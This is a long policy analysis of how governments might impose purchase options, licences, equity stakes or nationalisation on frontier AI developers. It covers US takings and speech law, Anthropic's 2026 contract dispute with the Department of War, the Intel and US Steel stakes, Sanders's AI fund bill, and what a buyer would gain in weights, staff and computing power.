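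The Supreme Court reached a different result in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), holding that a federal demand for part of raisin growers' crops was a taking. The demand was part of a marketing scheme to support prices, and it covered 47 per cent of the crop in 2002–03 and 30 per cent the following year. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to comply, and the government fined them nearly $700,000. The government argued that nobody had forced them into the raisin market, since they could have sold their grapes for wine. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that selling produce is not a special government benefit. He distinguished Monsanto's case because it involved dangerous pesticides, whereas raisins are a healthy snack.

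A developer would argue that it sold software for years without permission, as the Hornes sold raisins. The government would compare a model that can attack computer networks to a pesticide, and the evidence from 2026 favors that comparison for the most capable models. But the danger justifies some conditions more easily than others. *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) held that a condition on a building permit must serve the same purpose as refusing the permit would. Courts have applied this rule mainly to land. If they extended it to AI, compulsory testing would pass easily, but a right to buy the company cheaply would be hard to defend because a lower price for the state does not make a model safer.

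### A cheap option imposed on an existing company

Suppose investors value a developer at $400 billion and its net investment is $60 billion. Congress passes a law that lets the government buy it at net investment, and the government does so ten years later, when both figures are unchanged. The owners could sue for the other $340 billion. *Monongahela* suggests they would win most or all of it, unless the government could show that they had accepted the lower price in exchange for something.

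Announcing the option would not reliably lower the price the government has to pay. If investors saw a one-in-five chance of a purchase, the shares might lose $68 billion in value. But in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court said that a valuation must exclude any fall in value caused by the coming purchase. It is uncertain whether shareholders could claim the $68 billion before any purchase. Courts weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, and there is no close precedent.

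An option to buy at market value would avoid the dispute, but Congress has little reason to create one early, since it could compel a sale at that price later anyway. Limiting a below-market option to companies founded after the law takes effect would be safer, because their investors would know the rule before putting in money, but it would exclude the companies that matter most today.

The government's best argument for a cheap option on an existing developer relies on the 1978 rule in *Monsanto*. The government could require a permit for each new model, and a company that trained one would have knowingly accepted the terms. This might support an option over that model. Extending the option to the company's older models, offices and other products would look much more like the raisin scheme.

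### Whether a model licence restricts speech

Developers could also object under the First Amendment. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints, which require official approval before publication, than of punishment afterwards. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel decided in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling.

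Later courts accepted that code can be speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at the unlocking and not at any idea in the code. On this reasoning, model weights seem easier to regulate than source code, because people learn almost nothing from reading them. A model's answers are harder to classify. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, though other courts may disagree.

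A licence that tested whether a model could help build a biological weapon would have a reasonable chance of surviving in court, but one that let officials reject a model for its political answers would not. Procedure also matters. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law because it did not assure cinema owners of a prompt decision by a judge. The Court required short deadlines and put the burden of going to court on the censor. If courts treated models as speech, an approval system without deadlines would fail this test even if its safety standards were sensible.

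### How European judges treated a formula price

Britain nationalised its main aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977. The statute valued their shares at the average price they would have fetched between September 1973 and February 1974, the six months before Labour won power promising to nationalise them. This kept the threat of nationalisation out of the price, but it also excluded everything the companies achieved in the following three years. The formula made no allowance for inflation, although retail prices rose by about 80 per cent over that time. Former owners, including Sir William Lithgow, who had held shares in an engine builder, complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

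In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the European Convention's protection of possessions. It held that compensation must be reasonably related to a property's value, but that a government pursuing economic reform could pay less than full market value. The court would accept the government's formula unless it was clearly unreasonable. The owners of a company worth £10 million in the months used for valuation and £25 million at the takeover could therefore receive £10 million, whereas an American court would start from £25 million.

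The contrast has some practical importance because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the judges also held that the Convention's reference to international law protects only foreign owners, so Alphabet, DeepMind's American owner, could make a claim that Sir William could not.

### What developers need from the state

Most of these legal problems shrink when a company asks the state for something new and accepts terms in exchange. The state can ask for more when the company would find it harder to manage without that help.

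| What the developer wants | How it could manage without | Terms the state could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Use private land | Almost any, including an option to buy the site |
| Grid connection | Generate its own power | Rules on electricity use |
| Chips and export permission | Give up some foreign sales and data centres | Security and customer checks |
| Government contracts | Sell to private customers | Terms about the work itself |
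| Security clearances | Give up classified work | Vetting and security rules |
| Liability protection | Buy insurance or bear the risk | Almost any, if the protection is valuable enough |

Federal land comes closest to the railway grants. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres. A lease there could specify what the government may buy and at what price. But developers have plenty of private land available and would build there instead if the lease terms were demanding. Terms that a president sets alone may also not last. President Biden's order of January 2025 attached clean energy and security conditions to such leases, and President Trump revoked it six months later.

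Grid connections are scarcer, but utilities and state regulators control most of them, and utilities generally have to treat similar customers alike. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets the grid operator cut off new data centres in an emergency. That condition concerns the grid, but a utility would struggle to justify an unrelated one, such as a seat on a developer's board. A developer in a hurry can also bring in gas turbines instead of waiting for a connection, as Elon Musk's xAI has done.

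The US government decides which chips may leave the country, though it does not ration them among American buyers. Developers building data centres abroad therefore need its permission to export chips. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. Critics replied that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export control law of 2018 forbids licence fees. Export controls on the models themselves give the government even more leverage. In June 2026, such controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market. Export controls work quickly, but Congress wrote them to control what leaves the country, and using them to obtain shares or a purchase option would invite a legal challenge.

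The government has almost complete discretion over security clearances. The Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to one, and courts rarely review a refusal. But a developer that sells mainly to businesses can operate without one.

Liability protection is the most promising of these levers because only the state can provide it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what nuclear companies would owe after an accident and required them to carry insurance in return. Congress could offer developers a similar cap, or freedom from some state laws, if they took a charter. It could ask shareholders to give up only as much as the protection was worth to them. If protection saved the company in the earlier example $3 billion a year, and investors valued it at 15 times the annual savings, it would be worth $45 billion, and shareholders would not give up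 $68 billion for it. A cap would also leave some victims without full compensation and give developers less reason to be careful.

### Pressure through contracts: Anthropic and the Department of War

The main test of the government's power as a customer came in 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic had a top secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Department always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

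In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct industry for national defence. The court later noted that the two threats together implied Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

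Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March.

The Department wanted control because it feared that a model might refuse an order or stop working during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had wanted officials to call it in real time for exceptions to its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Hegseth called this a veto over military decisions.

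Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance data. It said it had no objection to the operation. The limits were contractual. Once the military had installed a model, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The company had offered to help the Department change suppliers.

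Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. The California court blocked the measures later that month, and the administration then removed the labels and allowed officials and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 8 April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation because it was unwilling to manage military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

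The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided most of the case for Anthropic, finding that the government had punished the company for criticising it, without first giving the company a proper chance to respond. She noted that the Department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

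On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Department. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still won the $200 million agreement. He concluded that the Department was not punishing speech, because it acted only after the company refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) excerpts his opinion.

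A difference in wording helps explain the split. The statute at issue in California covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it. The statute at issue in Washington uses the phrase "otherwise manipulate", which the majority took to include controlling a product for any motive. Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) also quotes the dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion.

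Katsas's timeline is persuasive about the Department's own purchases, since a customer that cannot get the terms it wants will normally go elsewhere. It does not justify requiring a company that makes boots for the army to stop using Claude in its payroll office. Lin found no authority for that ban in the statute she reviewed. A government that relies on its contracts can refuse to buy, but it needs other legal authority to stop third parties from buying.

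The pressure also failed to get the Department the term it wanted. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, which a developer with $10 billion in revenue could lose without serious harm. The wider ban could have done much more harm, but it was also the part most open to challenge.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

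## Public shares and takeovers proposed for AI companies

The US government could threaten to stop buying from Anthropic. Owning shares in a developer would also let it vote on how the company was run and receive part of the profits. In 2025 the Trump administration acquired shares in the chipmaker Intel and a golden share in US Steel (a share that lets a government veto certain company decisions). In 2026 proposals for AI companies ranged from a gift of 5 per cent of their shares to complete nationalisation.

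### The Intel and US Steel deals of 2025

The US government agreed to take a stake in Intel in return for about $8.9 billion in grants that it had already promised the company but not yet paid. The grants were for chip factories and a secure Pentagon supply programme. Under the agreement in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the government would receive up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at an average of $20.47 each, when the market price was $24.80. Intel issued about 63 per cent of the shares for the factory grants. The rest stay in escrow until the government pays the Pentagon money.

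In its announcement, Intel (2025) called the government's holding passive, with no board seat and no right to inside information. The government must vote with Intel's board on most matters, but it can vote freely on anything that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. Its interests as an owner, customer and regulator are most likely to overlap on those matters.

To become a shareholder under the deal, the government also gave up conditions on money Intel had already received. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, reports that Intel no longer had to share profits from an earlier $2.2 billion grant or return the money if it broke the terms.

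Intel also gave the government something close to a purchase option. If Intel's share of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 per cent within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. By July 2026 Intel shares were worth about $97 each, based on Roytburg's valuation of the government's holding, so the extra shares would have cost $4.8 billion and been worth roughly $23 billion. Other shareholders would bear most of that difference, which gives Intel a strong reason to keep the foundry. A trigger like this puts more direct pressure on a company than a purchase date 21 years away, although Intel may never have wanted to sell.

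The US Steel deal gave the government vetoes but no share of the profits. Nippon Steel of Japan agreed in 2023 to buy the company for $14.9 billion. President Biden blocked the sale in January 2025, and Trump allowed it that June on conditions. The government received a golden share, which lets it appoint one director and block decisions such as moving the headquarters, sending jobs abroad or closing certain plants (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). The share pays no dividends, and the government cannot sell it. Nippon also promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028.

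This was a bargain of the old kind, because Nippon needed permission that only the state could give. According to the Cato Institute's *Uncle Sam Shareholder*, Trump invoked the golden share within months, after US Steel said it would pause production at its Granite City plant in Illinois. The company had intended to keep paying the workers, but it dropped its plan to pause production.

### Senator Sanders's 50 per cent tax

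Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, released the text of his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would put half of every large AI company into a public fund through a one-time tax payable in shares, so the government would pay nothing for its stake.

According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would cover companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. It would apply 90 days after the Act became law, and later to other companies as they reached the threshold. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current prices. If that is half the value of the taxed businesses, they are worth about $14 trillion,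 so the estimate must include much more than the companies that train frontier models.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. One member would represent labour, and others would bring expertise in AI safety or managing large funds. The commission would use its votes to block decisions it thought harmful and to press for better ones. With half the votes, it could defeat any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

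Each year the fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value. That would be about $350 billion at first, or a little over $1,000 for every American if all of it went on direct payments. Companies that are losing money seldom pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise this sum. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from half to about 30 per cent after ten years, and the public's share of the votes would shrink with it.

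The bill would also require companies to separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in January 1982. Leddy writes in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the separated companies could not share directors or lend to each other. A company that failed to hand over its shares would still owe them, plus a $1 million penalty, which is trivial compared with a tax worth billions.

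The tax would reduce investment in companies that had not yet reached the threshold. An investor who would otherwise pay $100 million for a stake in a start-up would pay about $50 million if the start-up was certain to owe the tax later. Founders might also keep sales just below $200 million or move abroad. The Center Square quoted analysts who expected the bill to drive AI work offshore. The bill would still tax a company that moved its legal home abroad while keeping its management in the United States, but this does not address new companies that start elsewhere.

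Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the earnings. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in Leddy's article that the funds in Norway and Alaska invest income from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders's argument supports some payment for the use of human work, but not specifically half the company. It also gives little support for paying a dividend only to Americans, since people all over the world wrote the books and websites used to train the models.

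Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. If it passed, companies would argue in court that taking half their shares was a seizure requiring compensation, regardless of its label in the statute.

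### OpenAI's 5 per cent offer

Sam Altman suggested a public stake well before Sanders did. According to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*, he raised the idea with Trump in early 2025 and again with officials in spring 2026. The talks were about companies voluntarily giving shares to the government, perhaps to fund a dividend for every household. The Miami Herald reported in June that it was still unclear how the government would acquire the shares or how many.

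Trump endorsed the general idea on 5 June, saying of the public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that Altman wanted each leading AI company to contribute 5 per cent of its shares.

A fund on this scale could pay far less than the one Sanders wants. If five companies worth $1 trillion each gave 5 per cent, the fund would hold $250 billion. Paying out 5 per cent of that would give each American about $37 a year.

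The gift might benefit OpenAI. The Next Web cites a poll in which 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and a public stake could soften that opinion. It would also give the government a reason to keep the company in business. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and he calls a public stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer". That description fits a purchase of new shares better than a gift, because a gift brings the company no cash. But a gift may still let the company borrow more cheaply if lenders think the government will rescue it.

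Other developers did not join in publicly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had held no talks about a government stake. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the frontier developers, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that he cited the money the government had made on Intel. He also repeated his opposition to AI regulation, so on his account a stake would be an investment, not a safety measure.

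### Nationalisation, all at once or by degrees

The security researcher Bruce Schneier's plan for a public AI utility has a trigger, as Intel's warrant does, but the state would take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if the markets rejected them. It would buy them for their service rather than for profit, whereas a government with a purchase option would normally decline to buy a company whose value had collapsed. The price would probably be low, even with full compensation. The public might then take on the companies' running costs, though private owners would have kept the gains if the companies had succeeded.

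Ackerman would not wait for failure, though American courts would make the government pay more than he wants. Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, argued for nationalization on safety grounds in a 2023 Politico article, *There's Only One Way to Control AI: Nationalization*. Public ownership would let one authority stop a race between developers, but not one between countries.

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would gain control of AI developers more slowly, through a growing set of separate powers, because outright ownership would be difficult and often unnecessary. A government can vet a company's staff for security, restrict its exports, set the terms of its contracts and review its models. Each power has its own justification, but together they may mean that the company's owners keep the profits but make few of the important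 decisions.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits this prediction. The administration used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market and got OpenAI to delay a release, without owning a share in either company. Eichensehr and Deeks (2026), in *National Security and the New Command Economy*, describe the Intel and US Steel deals as part of a similar pattern of state control in the name of national security, and call some of the measures illegal. But the prediction is hard to disprove if every new rule counts as a step towards nationalisation. Control through many small powers is also easier to reverse than ownership, since a court can strike down some of these powers and a new president can abandon others.

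| Arrangement | When the state acts | What it pays | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase option | At a date or event set in advance | A price set by rule | The whole company, once it buys |
| Intel stake | August 2025 | About $8.9 billion in promised grants | Very little |
| US Steel golden share | When it approved the merger | Nothing | Vetoes and one director |
| Sanders's bill | 90 days after it becomes law | Nothing | Half the votes |
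| OpenAI's offer | When the parties agree | Nothing | Not settled |
| Schneier's plan | If the markets reject the companies | Probably little | The whole company |
| Ackerman's plan | At once | Almost nothing | The whole company |
| Soft nationalisation | As each concern arises | Nothing for the control itself | Particular decisions |

Sanders's bill specifies a threshold and a rate, so it would give investors in new companies as much advance notice as a purchase option would, but it would surprise everyone who had already invested. Under soft nationalisation, investors know neither the price nor the date in advance. OpenAI's plan needs no advance notice because the owners would agree to it, although a company that has just seen the government punish a rival may not feel free to refuse.

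### Can a government be owner, customer and regulator at once?

DeHaven thinks a government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. The federal government "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them," he writes, and it can also sue, prosecute or subsidise them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help that company grow.

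Suppose safety tests show that a model can help attackers break into hospitals, and suspending it would reduce the value of its $1 trillion developer by 10 per cent. A government with 5 per cent of the shares would lose $5 billion on paper, and one with half would lose $50 billion. Under Sanders's bill, voters would notice too, because a 10 per cent fall across the whole fund would cut the annual payment by about $100 a person.

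Cutting such payments can anger voters, as it did in Alaska. Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the state's oil dividend in 2016 to help close a budget gap, and Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore it. An AI regulator whose decisions reduced everyone's dividend could expect similar anger, and people would complain first to members of Congress.

The government already has a financial interest in these companies, however, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent. The tax applies to every company at the same rate, so it gives officials no reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would. Altman's plan for every leading developer to contribute would largely remove that bias, though the government would still have a reason to favour the companies in the fund over newcomers and models that anyone can download free.

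The government would gain little by favouring a company it partly owned when awarding contracts. If a $200 million contract earned the developer $40 million in profit, the government's share from a 5 per cent stake would be $2 million. The bigger problem would be that a losing bidder could reasonably suspect officials of trying to support the company's share price or please a president who boasted about it.

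Britain's Post Office was in a worse position in the 1880s, when it licensed the telephone companies that competed with its own telegraphs. Historians have usually concluded that it restricted telephones to protect its telegraph revenue, though Kay doubts that this made much difference.

More recent cases suggest that public ownership does not always decide how regulators behave. The US Treasury owned about 61 per cent of General Motors after the carmaker's bankruptcy in 2009, and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later the company began recalling cars with an ignition fault that a compensation fund eventually linked to 124 deaths. The federal road safety agency had considered investigating in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided against it both times. Ownership cannot be the whole explanation, because the government owned no shares in 2007.

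The British government owned about four-fifths of the Royal Bank of Scotland when separate regulators fined the bank £87.5 million in 2013 for manipulating interest rates and £217 million in 2014 over currency trading. These cases show that regulators can punish a state-owned company. But taxpayers, as the main shareholders, bore about four-fifths of each fine, so fines are a poor way to deter such a company. Suspending a model or removing a manager would work better against a state-owned AI developer.

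### Political abuse and concentrated power

The US Steel share shows how personal state control can become. According to AP's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout*, Trump or someone he chooses controls the share while he is president, but the Treasury and Commerce departments will control it under any other president. In *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump (2025) described himself as the share's holder and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to a board seat that the companies had described as one for an independent director.

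A president could do more damage with the same powers over an AI developer than by keeping a steel plant open. He could hold back a model that helped his opponents or have it answer political questions in his favour, and a small change to a model could reach hundreds of millions of users overnight. Informal pressure is also a concern. Shortly before Intel agreed to issue shares to the government, Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign.

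The public also can't easily see what the government owns. Roytburg found 30 deals in July 2026, spread across at least four agencies, with no single official list. Only one of them, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear legal authority to hold shares. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March, months after the government's stake had sent the price up. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets.

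During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the bank rescue fund with a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. The government's newer stakes in companies have none of these. Cato's count of companies in which the government held a stake rose from about 20 in early June to 40 by mid-November. At that point, *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) described the stakes as bids for control without an exit strategy.

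Fear of concentrated power crosses party lines. David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, attacked Sanders's plan in June as a step towards "corporate-government fusion" and warned of a Chinese-style system of social control. Adam Thierer, in his article for the R Street Institute, opposes even milder forms of state direction. His 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* argued that people should be free to try out new technology unless someone can show that it will do serious harm. On that principle, a public shareholder with a veto is worse than a safety rule because it can block a product without having to show any harm.

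Thierer's principle is less persuasive for models that can already attack computer networks, because waiting for harm before acting may allow severe damage. His worry about discretion still applies to them. If a law forbids the release of a model that fails a named test, a court can check whether officials applied the law properly, but reviewing how a shareholder votes is much harder.

Sanders also fears concentrated power, but in the hands of fewer than a dozen unelected technology executives. His commission would transfer part of their power to seven people, one of whom would have to represent AI safety expertise. Their independence would depend largely on whether the president could dismiss them. In March 2025 Trump removed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although its founding law allows removal only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct.

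A single owner with half of every large developer might also weaken competition between them. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that overlapping shareholders had raised American airline fares by 3 to 7 per cent, a finding other economists dispute. Less competition in AI could be useful if it made developers spend more time on safety tests. The commission's mandate includes both public safety and fair competition, and its members would have to choose when the two conflicted.

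### Passive shares, independent funds and public AI

One answer from supporters of public stakes is non-voting shares, which would prevent a president from using votes to direct a company. The Intel agreement comes close to this. However, the government would still have an interest in a high share price, and it would give up the influence that Sanders wants. The LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* criticises the Intel deal from the left as "capital without control, ownership without governance". The case for non-voting shares is strongest if the aim is to spread AI profits and a separate law deals with safety.

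An independent fund could keep decisions about the government's shares away from the officials who regulate AI. Norway's oil fund is the usual model, but it avoids conflicts between ownership and regulation mainly by investing only in foreign companies, which Norway does not regulate. It also generally holds no more than 10 per cent of a company's votes. An American AI fund would own shares in companies that its own government supervises, so its managers would need protection from dismissal and a rule against discussing pending safety decisions with the regulator. Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974 for a similar reason.

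The government would give up little by accepting these protections if it wanted only income. But according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, the administration aims to use its existing stakes to support important American firms and reduce dependence on China. A government that buys shares to support particular companies will find it hard not to interfere in them.

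Schneier's other proposal is for public bodies to build and run their own models as an alternative to corporate ones, without owning the private developers. He argued for this with Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, in *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023). The public could inspect how officials had trained such a model, and people who distrusted it could use a private one instead. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model of this kind with open weights and documented training data.

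Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, and a public developer would need a budget similar to those of the leading companies to match their models. A less capable public model could still be good enough for schools, courts and government offices, which often need reliability and privacy more than the latest abilities. But building one would give the state no control over the private models that worry people most. It would also make the government a competitor of the companies it regulates, as the Post Office was in the 1880s, so the regulator would have to hold the public model to the same safety tests as private ones.

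## What a state would acquire from a frontier AI developer

A government that bought a railway got the track, stations, engines and land, and the trains could run as usual the next morning. A frontier AI developer owns much less physical property. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to file a long account of its business, called an S-1, before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

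| Part of the company | What a buyer would get | How long it would last | What else the buyer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy, though perhaps not the only one | Months as a leading product | Chips, and software to run the model on them |
| Training methods | Code and research records | Uncertain, and not long if research stops | People or models able to improve them |
| Staff | Employment contracts | As long as each person chooses to stay | Competitive pay and plenty of computing power |
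| Computing power | Mostly leases and supply contracts | About five years for chips, up to 20 for power | Money to pay the bills |
| Data | Files, with limits on their use | Longer than a model | Users' permission |
| Customers | Contracts that many can end at short notice | As long as the product competes | An up-to-date model |

### Model weights and training methods

Weights are the easiest part to hand over because they are computer files. Those of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Weights are also easy to copy, so a government that bought a developer could not be sure that nobody else had them. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

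According to Schneier on Security, frontier models lose their value within months, and open-weight and Chinese rivals trail by only a few months. Measurements support this opinion. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field for roughly a year from March 2023, but DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, four months after OpenAI first showed o1.

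Anthropic lost ground in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that users disliked several of the company's Opus models that year, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

Test scores may understate the gap between rival developers. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold, to $33.2 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Customers could have used free models instead, so many of them evidently saw a difference worth paying for.

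Apart from their commercial value, a government might also want a model's weights to keep them from being stolen, since a model that can break into computer networks is still dangerous after a better one appears. But a government can require a developer to secure the weights without owning the company.

The methods for training the next model may be worth more than the current weights. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a buyer whose methods did not improve for two years would need eight times as much computing power as its rivals to produce an equally good model. The same study found that growth in computing power had contributed more to performance gains than better methods had. The balance may have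 shifted since then, given Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained some frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

A buyer would get the code and the records of past experiments, including the failures, which rivals never see. It would not automatically get the judgement of the researchers who chose the experiments. That judgement could matter less if AI takes over more of the research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of the company's business plan. If the plan works, the buyer would get the ability to improve the model along with the weights and code, and the value of the purchase would depend much less on which researchers stayed.

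### Staff

A government can take over employment contracts but cannot make anyone stay. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within days, the board agreed to reinstate him. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and owned the data centres OpenAI ran on, so it might have rebuilt most of the company without buying any shares.

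Technology companies have hired a start-up's key staff without buying the company. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a coding-tool start-up, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf, including its product, its brand and most of its staff.

In normal times, staff turnover is moderate. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67 per cent of OpenAI's. The greater risk is that many would leave at once after a takeover. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised Chinese laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to the state's computing power. An American laboratory would face the same problem, and it would probably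 be worse if pay were cut to civil service levels, as Schneier on Security proposes. Staff also own shares, so a low purchase price would take money from the people the government most needed to keep.

Some employees might stay under state ownership out of conviction. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors many employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they thought the company was not living up to it. A public owner that researchers trusted on safety could benefit from this, but it could lose their trust at the next election.

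### Computing power, owned and rented

Even a government that owned Anthropic outright would not have physical possession of the machines holding Claude's weights, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other suppliers own most of the data centres and chips that run Claude. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, while its computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.9 billion. By the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. These figures come from *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a trade newsletter's analysis of the S-1.

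However, the state would also take on the company's spending commitments. The Associated Press reports that by November Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which would come to $68 billion over a year at the same rate. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic gets computing power in return, so these commitments differ from ordinary debts. The company has had more demand than it could serve, and a buyer would be glad to have the commitments if demand held up, but they would be a heavy burden if customers left.

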